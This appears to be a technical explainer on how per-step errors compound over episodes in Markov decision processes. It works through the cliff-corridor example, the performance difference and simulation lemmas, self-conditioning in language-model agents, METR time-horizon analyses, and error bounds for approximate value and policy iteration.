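# How errors compound over an episode in Markov decision processes, and what this means for robust reinforcement learning

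## Markov decision processes, value functions and the contrast with one-shot prediction

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. It is typically used for navigation, robot control and board games. Most of the theory uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action brings a reward and helps determine the agent's next state. An image classifier's prediction, by contrast, does not affect which image it receives next. Because an agent's actions affect its later states, a small error can lose far more reward over a whole run than at the step where it occurs. Researchers call this effect error compounding.

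The effect matters for robustness, which means performing well when the inputs or the environment differ somewhat from those in training. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) warn that a policy learned in an idealised environment may fail catastrophically after small changes to the task or environment.

### The model

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s, a) for each state and action. The version most common in theory includes a discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, following Chi and colleagues.

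A robot stands in an endless corridor with a wall on its left and a drop on its right. The states are the cells of the floor, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the bottom of the drop. In each cell the robot has two actions. "Ahead" moves it one cell forward and gives a reward of 1, while "aside" takes it over the edge and gives a reward of 0. At the bottom, every action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the robot where it is.

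A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run of the process, the horizon H is the number of steps in it, and the return is the sum of its rewards. A robot that always goes ahead earns a return of H. One that first steps aside at step t earns t − 1, whatever its policy prescribes after that.

Many results assume that the process runs forever and multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A constant reward of 1 then adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. This sum, called the effective horizon, is also the average length of an episode that stops after each step with probability 1−γ. Scherrer and Lesner, in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, call the equivalence between H and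 1/(1−γ) informal. It is inexact because, with γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 100 still make up 37% of the total from a constant stream.

Discounting also makes delay costly. Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent on a grid that receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. A goal d steps away is worth γ^d, so the best policy takes the shortest path. (Their draft also multiplies every value by 1−γ, to keep values between 0 and 1. The formulas below leave that factor out.)

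### Values and greedy policies

The value function V_π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π. The action-value function Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, whether or not π would choose it, and follows π from then on.

With γ = 0.99 and the policy that always goes ahead, every cell of the corridor has value 100 and the bottom has value 0. In any cell, Q for "ahead" is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, and Q for "aside" is 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0. Going aside therefore loses a reward of 1 immediately and a return of 100 overall. With a fixed horizon H, the loss from a wrong step depends on when it happens, because the value of a cell at step h is H − h + 1, the number of steps left, counting step h.

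In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state. Its value functions are V∗ and Q∗. A policy is greedy with respect to an estimate Q if it takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The greedy policy for Q∗ is optimal, so many algorithms just estimate Q∗ and then use the greedy policy for that estimate.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value works even when the estimates are inaccurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly. If an algorithm estimates the value of "ahead" at 60 and that of "aside" at 0, it is off by 40, but the robot still walks straight. The corridor allows such a large error because the values of its two actions are far apart. When two actions are almost equal in value, a tiny error can reverse their order, but a single wrong choice between them then loses only the small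 difference in value.

### Two measures of error

The maximum norm of a function, written ‖·‖∞, is its largest absolute value. The maximum-norm error of an estimate is its largest absolute error over all states and actions. Suppose a state has two actions, left and right, whose true values are 5 and 4. An estimate of 5.3 and 4.2 has errors of 0.3 and 0.2, so its maximum-norm error is 0.3, and the greedy action is still left. An estimate of 4.4 and 4.5 has a maximum-norm error of 0.6, and the greedy action becomes right. If the maximum-norm error is below 0.5, half the gap between the true values, the greedy action is always left.

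A large error in a single state out of a million makes the maximum norm of the error large. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, call this norm conservative because a learning algorithm may well produce an estimate that is good on average but very wrong in some states.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. For a finite set of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose that in a given state an expert goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while a learner goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the expert always goes left and the learner goes right with probability ε, the distance is ε, the learner's error rate.

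Total variation distance also applies to state distributions, which describe how often each state occurs when a policy runs. If one robot always goes ahead and another sometimes steps aside and falls, the total variation distance between the distributions of their positions at any step is the probability that the second robot has already fallen, because until then it is in the same cell as the first.

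### The Bellman operators

The value of a state is the reward of one step plus the discounted value of the next state. A Bellman operator turns this relation into an update: it takes any guess V at the values and returns a new one. For a fixed policy π, with s′ as the random next state, the operator is

(T_π V)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ E[V(s′)].

The optimality operator takes the best action instead of the action of π:

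(T V)(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

V_π is the only function that T_π leaves unchanged, and V∗ is the only one that T leaves unchanged. Both operators are contractions. Applied to any two value functions V and W, they shrink the largest difference between them by at least the factor γ. Let d = ‖V − W‖∞. The proof takes three lines:

1. For any state s and action a, the quantities r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and r(s, a) + γE[W(s′)] have the same reward term, so they differ by γE[V(s′) − W(s′)], which is at most γd in size.
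2. With a = π(s) this gives ‖T_π V − T_π W‖∞ ≤ γd. (A policy that randomises only averages over actions, and an average of differences no larger than γd is no larger either.)
3. If two lists of numbers differ by at most γd in every entry, their maxima differ by at most γd, and so ‖TV − TW‖∞ ≤ γd.

Agarwal and colleagues prove the same inequality for Q, where the optimality operator maps Q(s, a) to r(s, a) + γE[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)].

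Value iteration starts from any guess and applies T repeatedly. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, starting at zero gives every cell the value 1 after one update, 1.99 after two and 2.9701 after three. The true value is 100, and the distance to it shrinks by 1% with each update, so it takes 459 updates to bring the distance below 1. Chi and colleagues give a general bound of (1/(1−γ)) · log(initial error/ε) updates to reach an accuracy ε, or about 461 here. Value iteration always converges, but it is slow when γ is close to 1, and an error that enters the estimate along the way fades just as slowly.

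### Prediction without consequences

In supervised learning, a model trains on pairs of inputs and correct outputs, then predicts outputs for new inputs. The standard assumption is that all inputs, in training and testing, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, point out that a learned policy violates this assumption because it influences the states it meets later.

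When every input comes from the same distribution, a classifier that errs with probability ε on each input makes εH mistakes on average over H inputs. At an error rate of 1%, that is an average of one mistake per hundred images. Mislabeling one image does not change the next image.

This count no longer holds when a model's outputs affect its later inputs, which can happen without a robot or a reward. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time has to use its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes over H items is H/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε). For an error rate of ε = 1% and H = 100, this is about 29 mistakes, whereas a model that always received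 the correct previous item would make one. The important distinction is therefore between inputs that stay fixed and inputs that depend on earlier outputs, and some models trained by ordinary supervised learning, like policies, have inputs of the second kind.

A classifier with fixed inputs is robust if no small change to an input changes its output. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) call a classifier "certifiably robust" only if it comes with an easily obtained guarantee that its prediction is constant within some set, often a ball, around any given input.

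A linear classifier with two classes illustrates such a guarantee. It assigns the class by the sign of w·x + b, and the distance from an input x to the boundary between the classes is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1), the distance is 10/5 = 2, so no shift of x shorter than 2 can change the label. If the label is wrong, it stays wrong under any shift that small. The guarantee for one input does not depend on any other input, so altering one image does not help an adversary change the label of another.

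### How an error spreads in an MDP

Unlike one-shot predictions, a policy's decisions are connected. An error can spread through repeated updates of a value estimate, through the states that a wrong action leads to, and through perturbed observations or transitions.

Updates can spread an error before the robot takes a step. In large problems an algorithm can apply the Bellman operator only approximately, according to Farahmand and colleagues, because it has samples of the transitions instead of the true probabilities, and because the family of functions from which it picks its estimate may not contain the right one. Suppose the estimate for cell 50 is 10 too high. After the next update the estimate for cell 49 is 9.9 too high, and after one more the estimate for cell 48 is about 9.8 too high. Contraction shrinks the old error, but every update can add a new one. Even if no new error exceeds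 ε in the maximum norm, the accumulated error can approach ε/(1−γ).

Once the robot moves, a wrong action changes the states it meets. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes how this usually unfolds for an agent that copies an expert. A small early error takes the agent to a state that the expert's demonstrations do not cover, where it makes further errors. Ross and colleagues put the worst case at H²ε mistakes over H steps, for a learner with error rate ε on the states that the expert visits. The cliff is the extreme form of this, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the H² factor in the same way, with a learner that is lost for the rest of the episode after its first mistake. The damage depends on the environment at least as much as on the policy. If the cliff were a low kerb that the robot could step back up at the next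 move, the same error rate would do little harm, provided the robot had learned to do so.

The remaining source of error is outside the agent. A knocked camera may show the robot half a metre to the left of its true position. The policy then chooses an action that suits the observed position rather than the true one, and the misstep changes the true state and every later observation. The transitions can also differ from those in training, for example on a wet floor. Chi and colleagues describe the robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities for each state and action may be the worst ones within a total variation distance σ of the expected ones. With σ = 0.01, an adversary can make one in a hundred "ahead" steps end at the bottom of the drop. A guarantee that small camera shifts never change the robot's action would not help on that floor, because every action the robot chooses there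 is already correct.

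## How a small error at each step becomes a large loss over an episode

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002, applies both to the cliff, where one slip loses the robot all its later rewards, and to the kerb, where a slip delays it for a moment. The lemma expresses the gap between two policies' returns as a sum of losses, one for each action. From these losses, we can work out whether the total loss grows in proportion to the horizon or to its square.

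### The performance difference lemma

Let π be a reference policy, such as an expert's, and let π̂ be a learner's policy. J(π) and J(π̂) are their expected returns over H steps from the same start. V_h(s) is the expected return from following the reference policy from state s at step h onwards, and Q_h(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there first and then following the reference policy. We set V_{H+1} = 0. In one episode, the learner visits states s₁, …, s_H, takes actions a₁, …, a_H and receives rewards r₁, …, r_H.

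1. Add up the differences V_h(s_h) − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) for h = 1 to H. Every value except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is V₁(s₁). This cancellation makes it a telescoping sum.
2. Subtract the learner's rewards from both sides: V₁(s₁) − Σ r_h = Σ [V_h(s_h) − r_h − V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})].
3. Average over all runs of the learner. The left side becomes J(π) − J(π̂). On the right, r_h + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) averages to Q_h(s_h, a_h) for any given state and action, because that is the definition of Q.

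The result is

J(π) − J(π̂) = Σ_h E_π̂[V_h(s_h) − Q_h(s_h, a_h)],

where E_π̂ is the average over the learner's runs. With discounting, the same steps give V_π(s₀) − V_π̂(s₀) = Σ_t γ^t E_π̂[V_π(s_t) − Q_π(s_t, a_t)].

The lemma is exact. Each bracket is the return lost if the learner chooses one action and the reference policy then takes over for the rest of the episode. This amount is negative when the learner's action is better than the reference policy's. The states come from the learner's own runs, so mistakes in states the learner never reaches add nothing to the loss.

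### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose that in every state the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities is at most ε. At step h, Q_h lies between 0 and H − h + 1, because at most that much reward remains. Two distributions within total variation distance ε give averages of such a quantity that differ by at most ε(H − h + 1), so this is the largest possible expected price of the action at step h. Adding the prices from h = 1 to H gives

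J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ εH(H + 1)/2.

In the discounted case, each action loses at most ε/(1−γ) in return and the discount weights sum to 1/(1−γ), so the total loss is at most ε/(1−γ)². One factor of H, or of 1/(1−γ), counts the steps at which an error can happen, and the other is the largest loss a single error can cause.

The cliff shows how close the loss can come to this bound. Let the reference policy always go ahead, and let the learner step aside with probability ε at every step. The learner receives the reward at step h only if none of its first h actions was wrong, which has probability (1−ε)^h. Its expected return is therefore

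(1−ε) + (1−ε)² + … + (1−ε)^H = (1−ε)(1 − (1−ε)^H)/ε.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected return is 62.8 out of 100, a loss of 37.2. The same error rate over 100 independent predictions gives an expected loss of 1.

| Error rate ε | Loss over 100 independent predictions | Loss in the cliff corridor, H = 100 | Bound εH(H + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91.0 | 505 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37.2 | 50.5 |
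| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

The lemma explains the gap between the last two columns. A robot that has fallen cannot lose any more return, so its later errors have no effect, but the bound counts a loss from errors at every step as if the robot had not fallen. When ε is small, the robot rarely falls and the overestimate almost disappears. With ε = 0.1, the bound is five times the largest possible return, which is too large to be informative.

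A different argument removes the overestimate and shows that the cliff is the worst case. Suppose both policies run side by side with shared random numbers, chosen so that the policies disagree as rarely as possible. In the same state, they then pick the same action with probability at least 1 − ε, and as long as they do, they receive the same rewards and move to the same states. They agree on all of the first h actions with probability at least (1−ε)^h, so their expected rewards at step h differ by at most 1 − (1−ε)^h. Summing this bound over the episode gives the cliff's loss. So if the policies are within 0.01 of each other in every state, the loss is at most 37.2 in any MDP with 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

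The exact form also shows that the loss grows quadratically only while the horizon is short compared with 1/ε, so that most runs still contain no error. With ε = 0.001, doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 nearly quadruples the loss, from 4.9 to 18.8. With ε = 0.01, the same change only about triples it, from 37.2 to 114.3. A robot with ε = 0.01 earns less than 99 on average however long the corridor is, so after a few hundred steps the loss grows linearly, by almost exactly 1 per extra step.

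With discounting, the loss from the cliff is ε/((1−γ)(1−γ(1−ε))). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is 9.1 and the bound is 10. If ε rises to 0.01, the loss is 50.3 and the bound is 100, which equals the whole value of the corridor.

The square comes partly from how rewards are scaled. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound on the loss of a learner that copies an expert. Up to a constant, it is R × H × ε, where R is the largest possible return of an episode and ε is the error rate on the expert's states. The paper notes that Ross and Bagnell showed this bound to be tight on MDPs with only three states. If every step can give a reward of 1, R equals H and the bound becomes H² × ε. If the corridor gave a single reward of 1 at its far end, R would be 1. With an error rate of 1%, the robot would then lose 0.63 on average over 100 steps,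 and it could never lose more than 1.

### When each error has a limited price

The bound on the loss is linear in H, rather than quadratic, if no single error can reduce the expected return by much. Suppose the reference policy is deterministic and, from any state, taking any one action and then following the reference policy lowers the expected return by at most c compared with following the reference policy throughout. By the lemma, the loss is then at most c times the expected number of times the learner's action differs from the reference policy's. If the learner errs with probability at most ε in every state it visits, that number is at most εH, so the loss is at most cεH.

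If a kerb replaces the cliff, the robot can step back up after a slip. The step off the kerb and the step back up each earn 0, so a slip reduces the total reward by 2. At an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is at most 2 over 100 steps and at most 20 over 1,000 steps, compared with 901 over 1,000 steps in the cliff corridor. The kerb limits the loss from each slip, a property researchers call recoverability.

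The lemma calculates the loss from each error as if the reference policy took over afterwards, whereas a real learner has to recover by itself. If the robot never learned how to recover, it makes another error at every step it spends beside the kerb, and each error adds at least 1 to the total loss. Its error rate in those states is close to 100%, so the linear bound with ε = 0.01 no longer applies.

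### Errors in a model of the environment

An agent can also learn the transition probabilities and use them as a simulator, a method called model-based reinforcement learning. The policy may then be the same in the simulator and the real environment, while the transition probabilities differ. The simulation lemma is the counterpart of the performance difference lemma for this case.

Let P be the true transition probabilities and P̂ the model's, within total variation distance ε for every state and action. For now the model has the correct rewards. Let V̂_h be the values of a policy π inside the model. Put V̂ in place of V in the telescoping sum and let π run in the real environment. The rewards cancel, and what remains is

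V̂₁(s₁) − J(π) = Σ_h E_π[ E_P̂ V̂_{h+1}(s′) − E_P V̂_{h+1}(s′) ],

where the inner averages are over the next state s′ under the model and under the true transitions. At most H − h of reward remains after step h, so each term is at most ε(H − h), and the total is at most εH(H − 1)/2. With discounting it is γε/(1−γ)². If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to ε_r per step, that adds no more than ε_r·H, because a wrong reward does not change the next state.

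For example, a model trained on a dry floor predicts that a robot going ahead for 100 steps earns a reward of 100. If the real floor is wet and each step ends in a fall with probability 0.01, the robot earns 63.4 on average. The prediction is off by 36.6, and the lemma's bound on the error is 49.5. Going ahead is still the best choice on the wet floor, so the robot loses no reward by choosing its actions with the wrong model. In general, a planner that picks the best policy inside the model loses at most twice the lemma's bound, because the model's prediction may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the truly best one, each by up to the bound.

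Total variation distance is a strict measure of error for physical models. If a deterministic model places a robot one millimetre from its true position, the total variation distance between the predicted and true positions is 1, the maximum, and the lemma gives no useful bound. For such models it makes more sense to track the error in millimetres. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most δ, and the true dynamics multiply an existing gap between two positions by at most L per step. If e_t is the error after t steps, then e_{t+1} ≤ L·e_t + δ. If e_0 = 0, then e_t ≤ δ(L^t − 1)/(L − 1), or δt when L = 1.

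Whether a given accuracy per step is good enough depends on L. With δ = 1 millimetre and L = 0.9, as for a system that settles back after a disturbance, the error stays below 10 millimetres however long the simulation runs. After 50 steps, it can reach 50 millimetres if L = 1, and 1.16 metres if L = 1.1, as for an object that is tipping over.

Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same two causes of what practitioners call compounding error. The model is imperfect, and after the first step its input is also wrong, because it is the model's own previous prediction. They use diffusion models, which generate a whole trajectory at once by removing noise in stages. This avoids feeding each prediction into the next, although they note that the generated trajectories can still deviate from the real dynamics.

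The usual training objective does not measure this growth. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) trained each neural network to predict the change in state over one step, with squared error as the loss, and then chained its predictions into simulated runs to train a policy. A low training loss means a small average δ on the recorded data, regardless of L. A policy trained inside an imprecise model also tends to fit the model's mistakes, sometimes with catastrophic results in the real environment. Clavera and colleagues call this problem model bias. To reduce it, they trained several models on different subsets of the data and learned a policy that could adapt to any of them with a single update. They also gathered new data with the adapted policies, which tended to go where the models were wrong. An older remedy is model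 predictive control, which plans again from the observed state at every step. Each new observation discards the error that has built up in the simulated positions, but replanning takes a lot of computation.

### When any error ends the task

Many tasks pay only for a complete success, such as a proof with no false step or a program that passes all its tests. If a task has H steps, each step fails with probability ε, and any failure is final, then

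probability of success = (1−ε)^H.

In the cliff corridor with its only reward at the far end, an agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 100 steps with probability 0.37 and 500 steps with probability 0.007. If the error rate per step is ε, the longest task the agent completes with probability s has ln(s)/ln(1−ε) steps. For s = 0.5 this is about 0.69/ε, or 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%.

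Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and stress its optimistic side. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, yet it makes the achievable task ten times longer. They state that the formula assumes that accuracy is independent and constant from step to step, and that the agent never corrects an error. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the same two assumptions in a 2023 talk.

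Both assumptions affect the result. If an agent repairs 90% of its errors before they do damage, its 50% task length at an error rate of 1% per step rises from 69 steps to about 690. Dependence between errors also matters. If half of all tasks are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, the average rate is still 1%. But the success rate over 100 steps is 57% instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in half of the tasks. The average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent finishes a long task.

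### Language models that read their own mistakes

A language-model agent works through a task by writing text and using software tools, and everything it has written becomes part of its next input. In MDP terms, that text is part of the state, so an early mistake can change the error rate of every later step.

Sinha and colleagues measured this on a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. All the models except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result, far higher than the model's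 error rate at the start.

The error rate per turn rose during the task. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong, so an old mistake carried forward in the sum did not by itself count as a new error. They considered two explanations for the rise, the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

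Both explanations held. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, but the drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will continue a text full of errors with more errors.

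For such models the product formula is too optimistic, because ε grows after the first error. The effect did not appear in "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Qwen3's thinking models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, deleting the earlier turns from the input also reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

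Thinking also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the product formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Large models that had to answer without any intermediate text could not get beyond six additions.

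A running sum is a much simpler environment than most. It has only one correct plan, and the count of unbroken runs excludes any run with a mistake, even if the agent corrects it. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning on more realistic tests, including one where the agent shops on a website, but how much loss a mistake causes there also depends on whether the agent can undo it.

### A half-life for AI agents

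METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, so METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

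Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the product formula explains these results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length and the 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, would have a 1.2% chance of failing per minute. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

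The model predicts that, for any agent, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. This gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Other estimates are further off. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, put the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The gap is largest for Claude Opus 4.5. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes, while METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

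| Agent or model of failure | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

METR fits one logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures and calculates both horizons from it, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The ratio between the horizons therefore depends only on how steep the curve is. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.20. The ratio of 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to a slope of 0.4, and a few unexpected results on very short or very long tasks could account for part of that difference.

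### Why the 80% horizon falls short of the prediction

Ord no longer assumes a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of success on a task of length t is exp(−(λt)^k). The failure rate is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. k changed little from older models to newer ones. The newer models had longer horizons because their λ was lower, which means a lower failure rate throughout the task.

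A failure rate may fall because agents become more reliable as they work, or because they repair their mistakes. It can also fall without either, if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, as Ord mentioned in a footnote to his first paper.

Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Within each group the failure rate is constant, so the ratio of the task length at 80% success to the length at 50% success is 0.32. On 21-minute tasks, the agent completes nearly all the easy ones and 62% of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is 80%. Overall success doesn't fall to 50% until tasks take 111 minutes, because the agent still completes 92% of the easy ones even though it fails almost all the hard ones. The ratio for the mixture is therefore 21/111, or 0.19. If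 the easy tasks have a half-life of 100 hours, it is 0.13.

METR's results show that difficulty is mixed in this way. METR runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded all six times on about a third, failed all six times on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every one of these tasks had a 50% chance of success, only 3% of them would show six identical results. Most of the uncertainty about whether an agent will complete a two-hour task therefore comes from which task it is, and relatively little comes from chance events during the attempt.

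Repair probably plays a part as well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic and quotes METR's admission that very few of them are "punishing". When a task is not punishing, an agent can often try again after a mistake, which the product formula assumes it cannot do. Success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough to separate the effect of repair from that of mixed difficulty. That would take repeated runs on tasks that differ only in length, as in the running-sum experiment.

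Success rates on ordinary research work also fall more slowly with task length than the squaring rule predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, whereas squaring 46% gives 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, whereas squaring 23% gives 5%. Again, the tasks varied widely in difficulty. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

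METR's newer estimates have not settled the shape of the curve. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and in March it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, so the ratio of 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 holds only for the original tasks and method. By May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

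Horizon estimates are most uncertain at the high reliability that many uses require. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

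## Worst-case error bounds for approximate value iteration and policy iteration

The errors in the cliff corridor and in METR's tasks happen while an agent is acting. Errors can also occur earlier, while a standard algorithm such as value iteration or policy iteration is computing the value estimate behind a policy. If every iteration has an error of at most ε in the maximum norm, the policy that either algorithm settles on can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ)² of return. The loss comes arbitrarily close to this bound in one known MDP, so a better guarantee requires a different algorithm or more knowledge of the errors.

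### The two algorithms

Both algorithms alternate between estimating values and choosing the greedy policy for the estimate. If the estimate is a state-value function V, the greedy policy takes the action that maximizes r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

Approximate value iteration applies the optimality operator T once per iteration, with an error e each time:

V_{k+1} = T V_k + e_{k+1}, where ‖e_{k+1}‖∞ ≤ ε.

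When the updates stop, the agent follows the greedy policy for the last estimate.

Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of the whole current policy π_k, then switches to the greedy policy for that estimate:

V_k = V_{π_k} + e_k, where ‖e_k‖∞ ≤ ε, and π_{k+1} is greedy for V_k.

The same ε is harder to achieve in policy iteration than in value iteration, because it bounds the error in a policy's value, which is a sum of rewards over all future steps. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) notes that evaluating a fixed policy by repeated updates, each with an error of up to ε, only guarantees values within ε/(1−γ) of the truth. At γ = 0.99, each update must be accurate to 0.01 to guarantee values within 1 of the truth.

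### How errors accumulate in value iteration

The optimal values satisfy V∗ = TV∗, and T shrinks differences by at least the factor γ. One iteration therefore gives

‖V∗ − V_{k+1}‖∞ ≤ ‖TV∗ − TV_k‖∞ + ε ≤ γ‖V∗ − V_k‖∞ + ε.

After k iterations,

‖V∗ − V_k‖∞ ≤ γ^k ‖V∗ − V₀‖∞ + ε(1 + γ + … + γ^{k−1}).

The first term is what remains of the initial error, and it vanishes as k grows. The second approaches ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.1 per update, the estimate can end up wrong by 10.

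The error reaches this limit if every update is too high by exactly ε in every state. The greedy policy then stays the same, because adding the same constant to all values does not change which action has the highest estimate. An error can change the greedy policy only if it is larger in some states than in others, so Scherrer measures an error by its span, the difference between its largest and smallest values over the states.

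### The loss from acting on a wrong estimate

In the early 1990s researchers who replaced tables of values with function approximators worried that small errors might lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, ruled this out, improving slightly on a result that Bertsekas had published in 1987. If an estimate V is within δ of V∗ in every state, its greedy policy loses at most 2γδ/(1−γ). The performance difference lemma gives a short proof:

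1. In a state s, let a be the optimal action and b the greedy policy's choice. The estimated value of b is then at least as high as that of a.
2. Each estimated value r(s, ·) + γE[V(s′)] is within γδ of the true Q∗. At worst the estimate for b is γδ too high and the one for a is γδ too low, so Q∗(s, b) ≥ Q∗(s, a) − 2γδ.
3. Each greedy action therefore costs at most 2γδ if optimal play follows. The lemma adds up these costs with discounting, which gives at most 2γδ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γδ/(1−γ).

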